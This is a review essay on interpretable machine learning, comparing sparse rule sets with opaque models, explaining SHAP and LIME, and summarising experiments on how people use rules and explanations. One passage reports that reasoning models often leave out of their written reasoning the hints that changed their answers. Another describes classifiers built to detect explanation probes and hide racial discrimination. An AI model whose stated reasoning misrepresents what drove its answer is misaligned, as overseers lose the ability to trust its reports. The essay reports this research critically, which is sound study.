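A short model can also compare better with a long one in use than in a test, because it gives people fewer chances to make typing errors. COMPAS, the commercial formula for predicting reoffending, needs more than 130 facts about a person. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). For the CORELS list, which needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, the figure is 3%.

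Rudin considers two possible laws, both of which would require someone to compare the accuracy of opaque and readable models. One would ban opaque models from some high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The other, weaker law would make anyone who introduces an opaque model report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### How large the gap is on tables

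*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) contains one of the broadest recent comparisons that include rule learners. It compares the paper's own method, FERL, with many others on 30 public data sets with up to 19,000 cases. The table gives the average accuracy of some of these methods.

| Method | Rules (or ends of a tree) | Accuracy |
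|---|---|---|
| FERL, compact | 6 | 77.8% |
| NeuRules | 19 | 79.3% |
| FIGS | 28 | 80.6% |
| CART decision tree | 175 | 79.8% |
| FERL, deep | 143 | 83.2% |
| Logistic regression | – | 81.1% |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | – | 85.6% |
| Random forest (opaque) | – | 86.6% |

Out of 100 cases, the random forest gets 13 wrong, the best rule learner 17, and the six-rule model 22. The best rule learner uses 143 rules, too many to be called sparse. The gap in accuracy is larger than one would expect from Rudin's argument, although some of the data sets have many classes, which a few rules can hardly tell apart.

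The June 2026 study *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* seems to point the other way. On 12 data sets, its best method averaged 84.5% accuracy with about seven rules, and a random forest averaged 85.1%. But the study limited the forest's trees to a depth of seven questions, which probably lowered its accuracy. The forest classified 84% of the MAGIC telescope signals correctly, less than the 85.3% that Dash's group got from a rule set. The study also limited RIPPER to ten rules, and RIPPER got only 66% of those signals right, compared with 85% in Su's tests. Rudin complains that researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with, which exaggerates differences between algorithms, but here the limits on the forest may have hidden a difference.

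Other recent work is less direct. Soegeng and colleagues say their rule learner, TT-Sparse, is competitive with TabM, a leading neural network for tables, but all three researchers work for a company that sells products based on TT-Sparse. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares readable models on 216 data sets, but does not include rule sets or boosted trees. It found no stable ranking of the models for classification, so a hospital or bank has to try several on its own data.

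Average accuracy can also hide the most important differences between models. In the fraud tests by Martins and colleagues, the opaque model caught far more fraud than the best rule set, but their overall accuracy may have been nearly the same because most payments are legitimate and easy to classify.

### Models that have learned from other tables

Since Rudin wrote, researchers have developed pretrained models for tables, such as TabPFN. These learn from many other tables, then predict new cases from a set of labelled examples without further training. According to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), one version of TabPFN substantially outperformed carefully tuned tree models on a broad set of tests. According to the same study, an earlier version has no built-in way of giving reasons and depends entirely on post-hoc methods.

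Direct tests of short rule sets against these models are hard to find, but two studies used some of the same data. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) tests a method that builds a short set of rules from a random forest. *TabLoRA* (2026) reports results for TabPFN and for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

| Data | SIRUS (rules) | XGBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.81 (8) | 0.82 | 0.84 |
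| German credit | 0.75 (20) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Credit approval | 0.91 (16) | 0.94 | 0.94 |

These figures are AUCs from studies that divided the data differently, so a gap of 0.01 is not meaningful. The rules come close to boosted trees on two of the three data sets, while the pretrained model is further ahead on German credit. TabPFN also reached an AUC of 0.77 on the liver patients, for whom Su's algorithms had returned rules with no features. The features therefore do contain information about who is ill.

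Some researchers use the stronger models to build readable ones. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that rule sets taken from boosted trees consistently did better than readable tree-based models learned directly from the data. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) uses pretrained models to generate the candidate conditions from which CORELS builds its lists. This needs far fewer candidates than listing every frequent combination, but performance drops by about 1.5% on small data sets.

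*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) goes further and uses a pretrained model for every prediction. The model selects past cases similar to the new one, and a weighted sum of the features, fitted to those cases, gives the prediction. The method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the pretrained model alone, but it beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, in 266 of 386 tests. A reader can see exactly how much each feature added to the sum, but not why the model selected those cases.

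### Images, sound and free text

The case for rules is much weaker when the columns of the table mean nothing by themselves. A condition like "pixel 4,071 is darker than 0.3" is useless as a reason, and it stops being true if the photographer moves the camera slightly. Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for pixels, and that the choice of algorithm matters for raw images and sound.

The results for SIRUS show the difference. On two datasets of heart patients, SIRUS and a random forest both had an AUC of 0.90. On sonar echoes, whose 60 features are energy levels in different frequency bands, SIRUS reached 0.80 and the forest 0.93. On spam emails, where most features are word and character frequencies, SIRUS reached 0.93 and the forest 0.99. But the gap can be large even when the features are meaningful. On a dataset of liver disorders, with ordinary blood tests as features, SIRUS reached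 0.65 and the forest 0.77.

Single words are easier to read than pixels but can still mislead. The condition "the note contains the word *stroke*" is also true of a patient whose doctor wrote "no history of stroke".

One way around this is to have a neural network detect features that people have names for, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and to learn rules from those. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried this with photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Their rules identified 65% of the birds, and logistic regression on the same features identified 71%. When they limited the regression to as many features as the rules used, it fell to 58%, so most of its advantage came from using more features. With photographs of animals, both methods reached about 95%. People can read the rules used to classify a bird, but they still can't see how the network detected features such as a blue wing.

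For images, Rudin suggests a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a blue jay. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from, and they calculate their predictions from these comparisons. They are evidence for readable models in a broad sense, but not for sparse rules.

### How SHAP and LIME explain a prediction

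The usual alternative is a post-hoc explanation, and the best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. To see how they work, suppose a very small model predicts heart disease whenever a man smokes and has high cholesterol. If half of all men smoke, half have high cholesterol, and the two are unrelated, then a quarter have both and the average prediction is 25%.

For a man with both, the prediction is 100%. SHAP divides the extra 75 percentage points between his features by revealing them one at a time, in every possible order:

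- **Smoking first.** The average prediction for smokers is 50%, so smoking adds 25 points. Cholesterol then adds 50.
- **Cholesterol first.** Cholesterol adds 25 points, and smoking then adds 50.

The average over both orders is 37.5 points for each feature.

LIME makes up variations of the man, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. If all four combinations of the two features count equally, the best fit is:

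prediction = −25% + 50% if he smokes + 50% if his cholesterol is high

For this man the sum is 75%, but the model predicts 100%. LIME gives more weight to variations that resemble his case, which improves the fit near it, but no weighted sum can match this model for all four kinds of man.

Both methods pick out the right two features. If "smokes" became false, the prediction would fall from 100% to 0%. The clause "he smokes AND his cholesterol is high" makes that clear, whereas SHAP's 37.5 points could be misread as the effect of smoking on the prediction.

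### When the explanation and the model disagree

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, since one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

Even if an explanatory model matches every prediction of the original model, it may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model can appear to depend on race without using it. COMPAS is secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether it uses race. Rudin would rather call such results "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

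An explanation can also leave out too much. Heat maps show which parts of a picture influenced a neural network. Rudin prints two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly identical.

Someone who wants to hide what a model does can exploit LIME and SHAP. In a 2020 experiment cited by Soegeng and colleagues, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race when applied to real people. The classifiers detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate and handled them differently, so the explanations pointed to harmless features.

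Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read but may be no more faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a convincing explanation does not by itself show how a model reached its answer.

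### In defence of an imperfect explanation

A better model whose explanations are sometimes wrong can still be more useful than a worse model with faithful ones. In the fraud tests, the opaque model caught 53 of every 100 frauds and the rule set caught 38. If the post-hoc explanations identify the right features for 90% of the frauds the model catches, an investigator gets a sound lead on about 48 frauds, ten more than from the rules, and a misleading lead on another five. The rules provide more sound leads only if the explanations are right less than about 72% of the time (38/53).

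Rudin objects that nobody can tell which explanations are wrong. That is true of a refused borrower or a judge deciding on bail, but an investigator can often tell by opening the file and finding nothing unusual in the details given as reasons. An imperfect explanation is therefore easier to defend when an expert uses it to decide where to look than when it is used to justify a decision to the person affected.

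Rough explanations can also expose gross errors. Rudin mentions a neural network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to respond to the word "portable", which identifies the type of machine on X-ray images. She says even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

### Two equally good rules, two different reasons

A sparse rule always gives its own reasons correctly, but a slightly different rule might have predicted just as well for other reasons. Here are 100 invented patients:

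| Diabetes | Obesity | Patients | Became ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 27 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| No | No | 50 | 3 |

The rule "has diabetes" flags 40 patients, 8 of whom stay healthy, and misses 8 who become ill, so it makes 16 errors. The rule "is obese" also makes 16. Requiring both conditions or accepting either one still gives 16 errors, but these rules are one condition longer. A program that penalises length would prefer the two shorter rules, but its choice between them would be arbitrary.

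Both rules make the same prediction for the 30 patients with both conditions, but one gives diabetes as the reason and the other gives obesity. Which reason these patients hear can depend on a single patient in the data. If the data lacked one of the five ill patients who have diabetes but aren't obese, "is obese" would make 15 errors and "has diabetes" would still make 16, so the program would choose the obesity rule.

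The same Rashomon set of good models that makes Rudin hopeful of finding a simple one also means that the features in the chosen model may not be special. She sees this as an advantage, because an expert can pick the model that makes the most sense, though she notes that some other researchers disagree. The choice helps a doctor who can compare several models, but not a loan applicant, who hears only the reasons from the model the lender picked.

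### Making learned rules more stable

Small changes to real data can alter much more than one condition. Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, observed that removing only 2% or 3% of the cases can produce quite a different decision tree. Bénard and colleagues cite this observation and argue that experts rightly distrust a model that changes like this, because its rules are partly arbitrary.

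Their method, SIRUS, keeps only the rules that turn up again and again:

1. It divides each measurement at ten quantiles, and only those values can serve as cut-offs. Otherwise two samples would hardly ever produce exactly the same rule, since one might cut blood pressure at 139.5 and the other at 140.5.
2. It grows thousands of small decision trees, each from a random sample of cases and with a random choice of features at every split.
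3. It counts how many trees contain each series of conditions, and keeps those above a set frequency.
4. It removes rules that add nothing to more frequent ones.
5. To predict a new case, it takes the average of what all the remaining rules predict.

Bénard's group measured stability by training each method on different nine-tenths of the data and calculating the share of rules that two of the resulting models had in common. This share averaged 73% for SIRUS and 34% for RIPPER over 19 data sets. The table gives the share, followed by the AUC, for four of those data sets.

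| Data | RIPPER | Bayesian rule list | SIRUS | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 21%, 0.71 | 73%, 0.75 | 81%, 0.81 | –, 0.83 |
| German credit | 22%, 0.62 | 41%, 0.67 | 66%, 0.75 | –, 0.80 |
| Heart (Statlog) | 41%, 0.79 | 75%, 0.78 | 83%, 0.90 | –, 0.90 |
| Sonar | 4%, 0.74 | 19%, 0.56 | 55%, 0.80 | –, 0.93 |

Bénard and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SIRUS will almost certainly produce the same rules from two separate samples if both are large enough. This is strong evidence that a learned rule need not result from chance features of the sample.

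The price is a less direct reason. On the Titanic data, SIRUS learned seven rules, each with one survival rate for passengers who fit it and another for everyone else. A woman in second class with a £13 ticket and no parents or children aboard gets:

(74 + 56 + 95 + 50 + 35 + 64 + 72) / 7 ≈ 64%

The 95% comes from one rule and is the share of women in first or second class who survived. The other six rules pull her prediction down to 64%, and the seven together can't give anyone more than 66%. SIRUS ranks passengers well, with an AUC of 0.83, but its percentages are poor estimates of risk, and the reason it gives for each prediction is an average of seven rules.

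Unstable rules can still give stable predictions. In Iyengar's drug audit, the two differing rule lists ranked the same ten prescribers highest. That agreement is enough for choosing whom to visit first, but not for someone who has to defend the reasons.

### Earlier rules belong to the reason

Yang's (2024) Leiden University doctoral thesis, *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, gives the example of a patient with a fever. The model predicts flu because of the fever, but a higher-priority rule predicts dysentery for anyone with blood in the stool. The full reason for predicting flu is therefore "fever, and no blood in the stool". A doctor who hears only "fever" doesn't learn that blood in the stool would change the diagnosis.

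The full reason for a rule list's prediction gets longer further down the list, because it includes the fact that no earlier rule applied. Rudin points out that falling rule lists have the shortest reasons for the patients at highest risk, where short reasons matter most.

Rule sets avoid this problem when all the clauses predict the same thing, as in Su's method. Rudin adds that such a rule set could have hundreds of clauses and still give a refused borrower a short reason, because any clause that holds is enough for the refusal.

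Order matters again when different rules predict different diseases. If a patient fits both a flu rule and a dysentery rule, the program has to choose between them. Yang notes that existing methods often follow the rule with the best past accuracy or a similar score, which implicitly puts the rules in order. Yang's method, Truly Unordered Rule Sets, penalises overlapping rules during learning if their probabilities are very different. In the thesis's tests, choosing at random among the rules that fit a case hardly affected performance, so any one of them can serve as the reason.

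### People whom no rule covers

Learned rule sets can leave most people with a default prediction and no rule to explain it. In the tests reported in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, RIPPER's rules covered an average of 31% of cases, and those of IDS, a more recent method, covered 35%.

Low coverage is sometimes acceptable. If 6% of patients have a disease, a perfect set of rules for detecting it covers only that 6%, and the other patients may be satisfied to hear that they show none of the signs. But if the rules describe who should get a loan, the applicants who are refused get no reason.

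The study's main method learns rules for every outcome and is designed to cover as many people as possible. It takes hundreds of candidate rules from boosted trees and keeps those that are short and accurate enough. Then it repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most people and discards any others that overlap with it too much. Suppose rule A covers 60 people, rule B covers 50, of whom 45 are also covered by A, and rule C covers 30, of whom 6 are also covered by A. With a 50% overlap limit, the method picks A, discards B because A already covers 90% of its people, and then picks C. A and C cover 84 people, whereas A and B would cover only 65.

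| Method | Cases covered | Accuracy | Number of rules | Conditions in the longest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 97% | 85% | 7 | 4 |
| DefragTrees | 90% | 76% | 6 | 10 |
| IDS | 35% | 82% | 8 | 4 |
| RIPPER | 31% | 80% | 7 | 5 |

These figures are averages over the 12 data sets. DefragTrees already covered nearly all cases, but its rules were long and it was less accurate, so the new method's contribution is to combine high coverage with short rules. On census income data, the new method covered 90% of cases and IDS covered 6%.

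A rule can cover a person and still be a poor reason, because the method may, depending on its settings, accept a rule that is right for only 60% of the people it covers. If a person matches rules for two different outcomes, the user has to choose between them, for example by following the more accurate rule. That brings back the hidden ordering of rules that Yang warns about.

FERL marks cases that its rules do not cover as uncertain. As in FLARE, conditions can be partly true, and when a case fits the rules only weakly, FERL counts the missing support as ignorance. If too much is missing, it outputs several possible classes, or all of them, which amounts to giving no answer. In tests on 30 data sets, the deep version gave a single answer in 74% of cases, and the correct class was among its answers 92% of the time. A doctor can then look more closely at the patients the rules cover poorly,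 whom a default prediction would have treated as ordinary cases.

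## Experiments on whether people understand rules and decide better with reasons

FERL can identify which patients its rules cover poorly, but only experiments with people can show whether doctors would use that information well. Rule learning rests on the assumptions that readers understand a rule better when it has fewer conditions and decide better when they know the reasons for a prediction. Experiments partly support the first assumption but provide little support for the second.

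### Shorter formulas are easier to learn

Su and colleagues justify counting conditions by citing an experiment in Feldman (2000), *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*. People saw drawings of amoebas that differed in a few yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. In each round, some of the amoebas belonged to an invented species. People saw all the members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted them one by one from memory.

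Feldman expected a species to be hard to learn if the shortest logical formula for it is long. He measured length much as Su's group measures sparsity, by counting conditions. Here are three species that each include four of the eight possible amoebas, using the features dark (D), round (R) and large (L):

| Members of the species | Shortest formula | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All dark ones | D | 1 |
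| Those that are both dark and round, or neither | (D AND R) OR (NOT D AND NOT R) | 4 |
| Those with none or exactly two of the three features | (D AND ((R AND NOT L) OR (NOT R AND L))) OR (NOT D AND ((R AND L) OR (NOT R AND NOT L))) | 10 |

There are six types of species with four members out of eight. Psychologists had ranked them by difficulty in 1961 but found no simple explanation for the ranking. Feldman noticed that their shortest formulas have 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 conditions, which matches the ranking exactly. He then tested 41 types on 215 people and found that they made more mistakes when the formula was longer. They also did better when fewer than half of the amoebas belonged to the species. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance. In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but pointed out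 that it covers only a restricted kind of concept.

The heart rule has the same logical structure as one of Feldman's types. It puts three of the eight kinds of man at high risk, and the shortest formula for them, "smokes AND (high cholesterol OR high pressure)", has three conditions. So does the shortest formula for low risk. But a rule set can't put an OR inside a clause, so it needs four conditions for high risk and three for low risk. The low-risk version is therefore simpler by Su's count, but Feldman's results suggest that people would learn the high-risk version more easily because it describes the smaller group.

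A more serious problem with applying the experiment to rule learning is that Feldman's participants had to work out the species from examples, without seeing a formula, whereas a doctor reads a rule that a computer has already found. A concept that is hard to discover from examples may be easy to apply as a written rule.

### Tables, rule sets and rule lists

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several measurements in a weighted sum. Participants used finished models to answer questions about lending. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

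Larger models generally made the same participants slower and less accurate, which supports using sparsity to compare models in the same format, but it can mislead when the formats differ. A decision table usually has more to read than a rule because it spells out combinations that the rule leaves implicit, as the eight-row table of men did for the three-condition heart rule. But people apparently find it easier to look up a row than to work through the logic.

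Rule sets and rule lists also differ in how easily people read them. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) gave 47 Stanford students either a rule set from their own learning method or a rule list from the Bayesian method of Letham's group. Both models were learned from the records of about 150,000 patients and predicted which of six diseases a patient had. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether a smoker with a respiratory illness must have lung cancer according to the model. Each also wrote two descriptions of the patients that the model predicts have a given disease.

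| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

When reading rule lists, the students often forgot that a rule applies only to patients who don't match any earlier rule. They were taking a data mining course and already knew what "else if" means, so doctors would probably make this mistake at least as often.

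The difference in correct descriptions is too large to dismiss, but some of the other figures are less reliable. The students wrote 94 descriptions, and the two judges agreed about 84 of them. If half of those came from rule lists, the average of 397 seconds is based on only about seven correct descriptions. The two models differed in content as well as format, because the rule list had no line for the two rare blood cancers.

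The writing task particularly suits rule sets, because a rule set describes each disease in self-contained rules. A doctor using a list for one patient only has to find the first rule that fits. The students didn't have to do this, so the experiment doesn't show which format is better for finding the reason for one patient's prediction.

The rules in the set aren't fully independent either, because a patient can fit the rules for two diseases. In tests by Lakkaraju and colleagues, a tie-break or the default label decided 14% to 22% of cases.

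### Which kinds of complexity slow a reader down

Counting conditions treats them all as equally hard to read. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used handwritten rule sets to test several kinds of complexity separately. The rules recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no long breaks.

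Some rule sets used a new concept, a combination of conditions that appeared in several lines. The researchers either named and defined it separately or wrote it out in full each time. The table shows how much longer people took to answer correctly with each change.

| Change to the rule set | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
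| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| Each condition appears in one more line | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

The effect in the last row could be due to chance. The effects in the first two rows were statistically clear in only one of the two settings, while those of new concepts were clear in both. A new concept slowed readers as much as five or six extra lines did.

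Suppose a clinic's rules repeat "smokes AND is over 60" in four places. To shorten them, the clinic could define this once as "raised risk" and use that name afterwards. The rules would then contain fewer conditions, but according to this experiment people would take longer to read them. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that a separate definition may make the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might help.

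None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and those who couldn't do the task had already dropped out, so extra difficulty would mostly make people slower. A doctor in a hurry might make mistakes instead of taking longer.

The type of question mattered more than most changes to the rules. Participants were slowest and least accurate when they had to say whether changing one fact would change the outcome. In most experiments, this took them 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation. People who are refused a loan ask the same kind of question when they want to know how to get it. A program can answer instantly by trying the changes, so there is little reason to make people work it out from the rules.

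The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 non-experts to different explanations of a medical image classifier. Those who saw how the image would have to change for a different prediction reported better understanding and greater trust and satisfaction than those who saw explanations from LIME or another method that marks important areas.

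### Why a longer rule can be more convincing

A reader may understand a rule perfectly and still not believe it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, asked online workers which of two learned rules seemed more plausible. Most pairs consisted of a short and a long rule that covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally reliable. For example, two rules of this kind for poisonous mushrooms are:

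- The mushroom has a foul smell.
- It has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a stalk that is silky above the ring.

In the data, the first rule covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and the second covers 2,192, and neither covers an edible one. The first rule is clearly better if judged by sparsity.

The researchers collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules. They measured the link between a rule's length and its plausibility on a scale from −1 (people always prefer the shorter rule) to 1 (people always prefer the longer one), where 0 means no relationship.

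| Subject of the rules | Link between length and plausibility | After a check on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in a country | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of life in a city | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | – |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Participants didn't prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects, and they preferred longer ones in two. One reason may be how people understand the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not only people who are both friends and colleagues. A reader who understands a rule this way will think that every extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it applies to fewer. The researchers therefore repeated the test with new participants, who first had to answer questions that depended on the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared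 for cities but remained for mushrooms.

The participants were not experts, and the researchers chose topics in which they could understand the rules but not easily check them. But Fürnkranz and colleagues describe similar evidence from medicine, a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree program's rules as too short. The experts preferred a method that listed all the facts for and against a diagnosis, much like the German heart specialists who ranked a two-condition rule last.

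The best length for a rule may depend on what the reader already knows. In a 2011 experiment, 100 students found larger models more comprehensible when the subject was employment, which they knew something about, but smaller ones more comprehensible when it was fitting contact lenses. A doctor who knows the disease may therefore want a rule with more conditions than a patient would.

In a 2014 position paper, Freitas argued against using size as the only measure of comprehensibility, because size counts the symbols in a model but ignores their meaning, and because users may reject a very small model as too simple. The voice-recording rule for Parkinson's disease illustrates the first objection, since "recurrence period density entropy" counts as one condition, just as "smokes" does. The experiment on new concepts also supports Freitas, because it showed that a model can become shorter but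 slower to read.

Limiting the number of conditions in a rule is still useful, because nobody can follow hundreds of them. But these experiments don't show that three conditions are better than five. A learning program that removes two familiar conditions to lower its sparsity penalty may therefore make the rule less convincing without making it easier to understand.

Plausibility can also mislead readers about how far to trust a rule. In another test, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how many cases each film rule covered and how often it was right. People preferred rules that were right more often but paid no attention to the number of cases. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films and the second for 29 of 55. The second has a slightly higher success rate, 53% against 52%, but with so few films the difference is not meaningful. Printing the number of patients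 beside each line of a rule list may therefore not be enough to warn a doctor that a line is based on very few.

### A simple formula that people could see

Even people who understand a model may not make better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that adds up weighted features.

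In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the researchers either showed or hid its formula. The fifth group had no model. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models usually gave the same rounded price. Any difference between the groups with a model therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

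For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of participants who had the hidden eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the average participant.

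When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The mistake was on the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms alone contributed more than a million dollars and the prediction was far too high. A second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to a tenth, had the same result.

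The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third, about 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw a model, and those with a visible formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment was unusual, and among them, those with a visible formula did almost as well as those without one.

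This is the most relevant of these experiments to sparse rules because the formula was the model itself, not a post-hoc explanation. However, the formula used weights instead of clauses, and the participants were neither estate agents nor buyers with money at stake. A clause might draw attention to an odd case better than a formula does, or it might distract people just as much.

Readability may help more when experts inspect a model in advance than when people use it on one case after another, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the story of the asthma rule. Researchers recognised that rule as dangerous by reading it, but they were looking for faults before anybody used it, while the participants in the price experiments were making a series of estimates. For people in the second situation, the experiments suggest two simple aids: asking for their own judgement before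 showing the prediction, and pointing out unusual cases.

### Clinicians with good and bad advice

Experiments with clinicians mostly use post-hoc explanations of opaque models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates one of these experiments among the more reliable. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Nearly all the benefit came from the prediction, since the heat map added only seven correct answers out of 875, which could easily be chance.

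*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped. But all the advice in the experiment was correct, so any explanation that made people agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy, even if it didn't help them recognise a mistake.

In a hypothetical example, a diagnosis has two possible answers, and doctors who see no explanations accept 85% of correct predictions and 60% of wrong ones. Explanations make the predictions more persuasive, so doctors who see them accept 95% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones.

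| Model is right for | Doctors right without explanations | Doctors right with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 patients | 85 | 95 |
| 80 of 100 patients | 76 | 80 |
| 50 of 100 patients | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In every row, the explanations are equally persuasive and halve the share of the model's mistakes that doctors catch. They still raise accuracy whenever the model is right for more than two thirds of the patients. An experiment with a good model can therefore make explanations look helpful even though they make doctors worse at catching the model's mistakes.

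Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as one that leaned towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. Without any model, the clinicians diagnosed the cases correctly 73.0% of the time.

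| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, and this small improvement could be due to chance. So the heat maps did not protect clinicians from the model's bias. A heat map shows which areas of an image influenced a prediction, but it can't show that the prediction depended on the patient being over 80. A rule with that condition would make the bias visible, which is an advantage over the explanations in this experiment. But nobody tested whether clinicians would have noticed the condition and rejected the prediction, or would have found pneumonia in an old patient plausible.

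Doctors may also overlook an explanation when they need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive care doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while researchers tracked their gaze. The doctors decided on fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. They looked longer at the advice when it was unsafe, but not noticeably longer at the explanation beside it. What they said about the explanations' usefulness also didn't match how much they looked at them, which is another reason to be cautious about surveys of what doctors want.

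Another way to test whether people use explanations is to give them false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this with its insulin-dosing model. For ten cases, it shuffled the explanations so that the contributions were attached to the wrong features, without telling the doctors. If doctors are just as accurate and confident with false explanations as with true ones, they can't be relying on the content of the explanations. The same test would be easy to run with a rule set, by showing the clause that applies to a different patient.

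### Professional fraud analysts

Two studies tested explanations on fraud analysts reviewing real transactions. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) gave analysts information in three stages: the transaction data alone, the data with a model's score, and the data with the score and an explanation. The score came from a model in use, and the explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter credits each feature with the changes it makes to the prediction along the branches of a decision tree.

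The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Comparing only the last two stages would show the benefit of explanations but miss that the analysts were more accurate with neither the explanations nor the score.

Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, extended this experiment, made it more like the analysts' normal work, and reached quite different conclusions. Compared with the score alone, none of the explanations significantly changed the analysts' mistakes or the money at stake in them, and no explanation method did better than another. Analysts were significantly slower with TreeInterpreter, with the version of SHAP designed for trees, and with all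 the methods taken together than with the score alone.

Most of the explanations also made analysts decline fewer payments, but this didn't improve the results. Because speed is worth money to a fraud department, the researchers conclude that the explanations made things worse overall.

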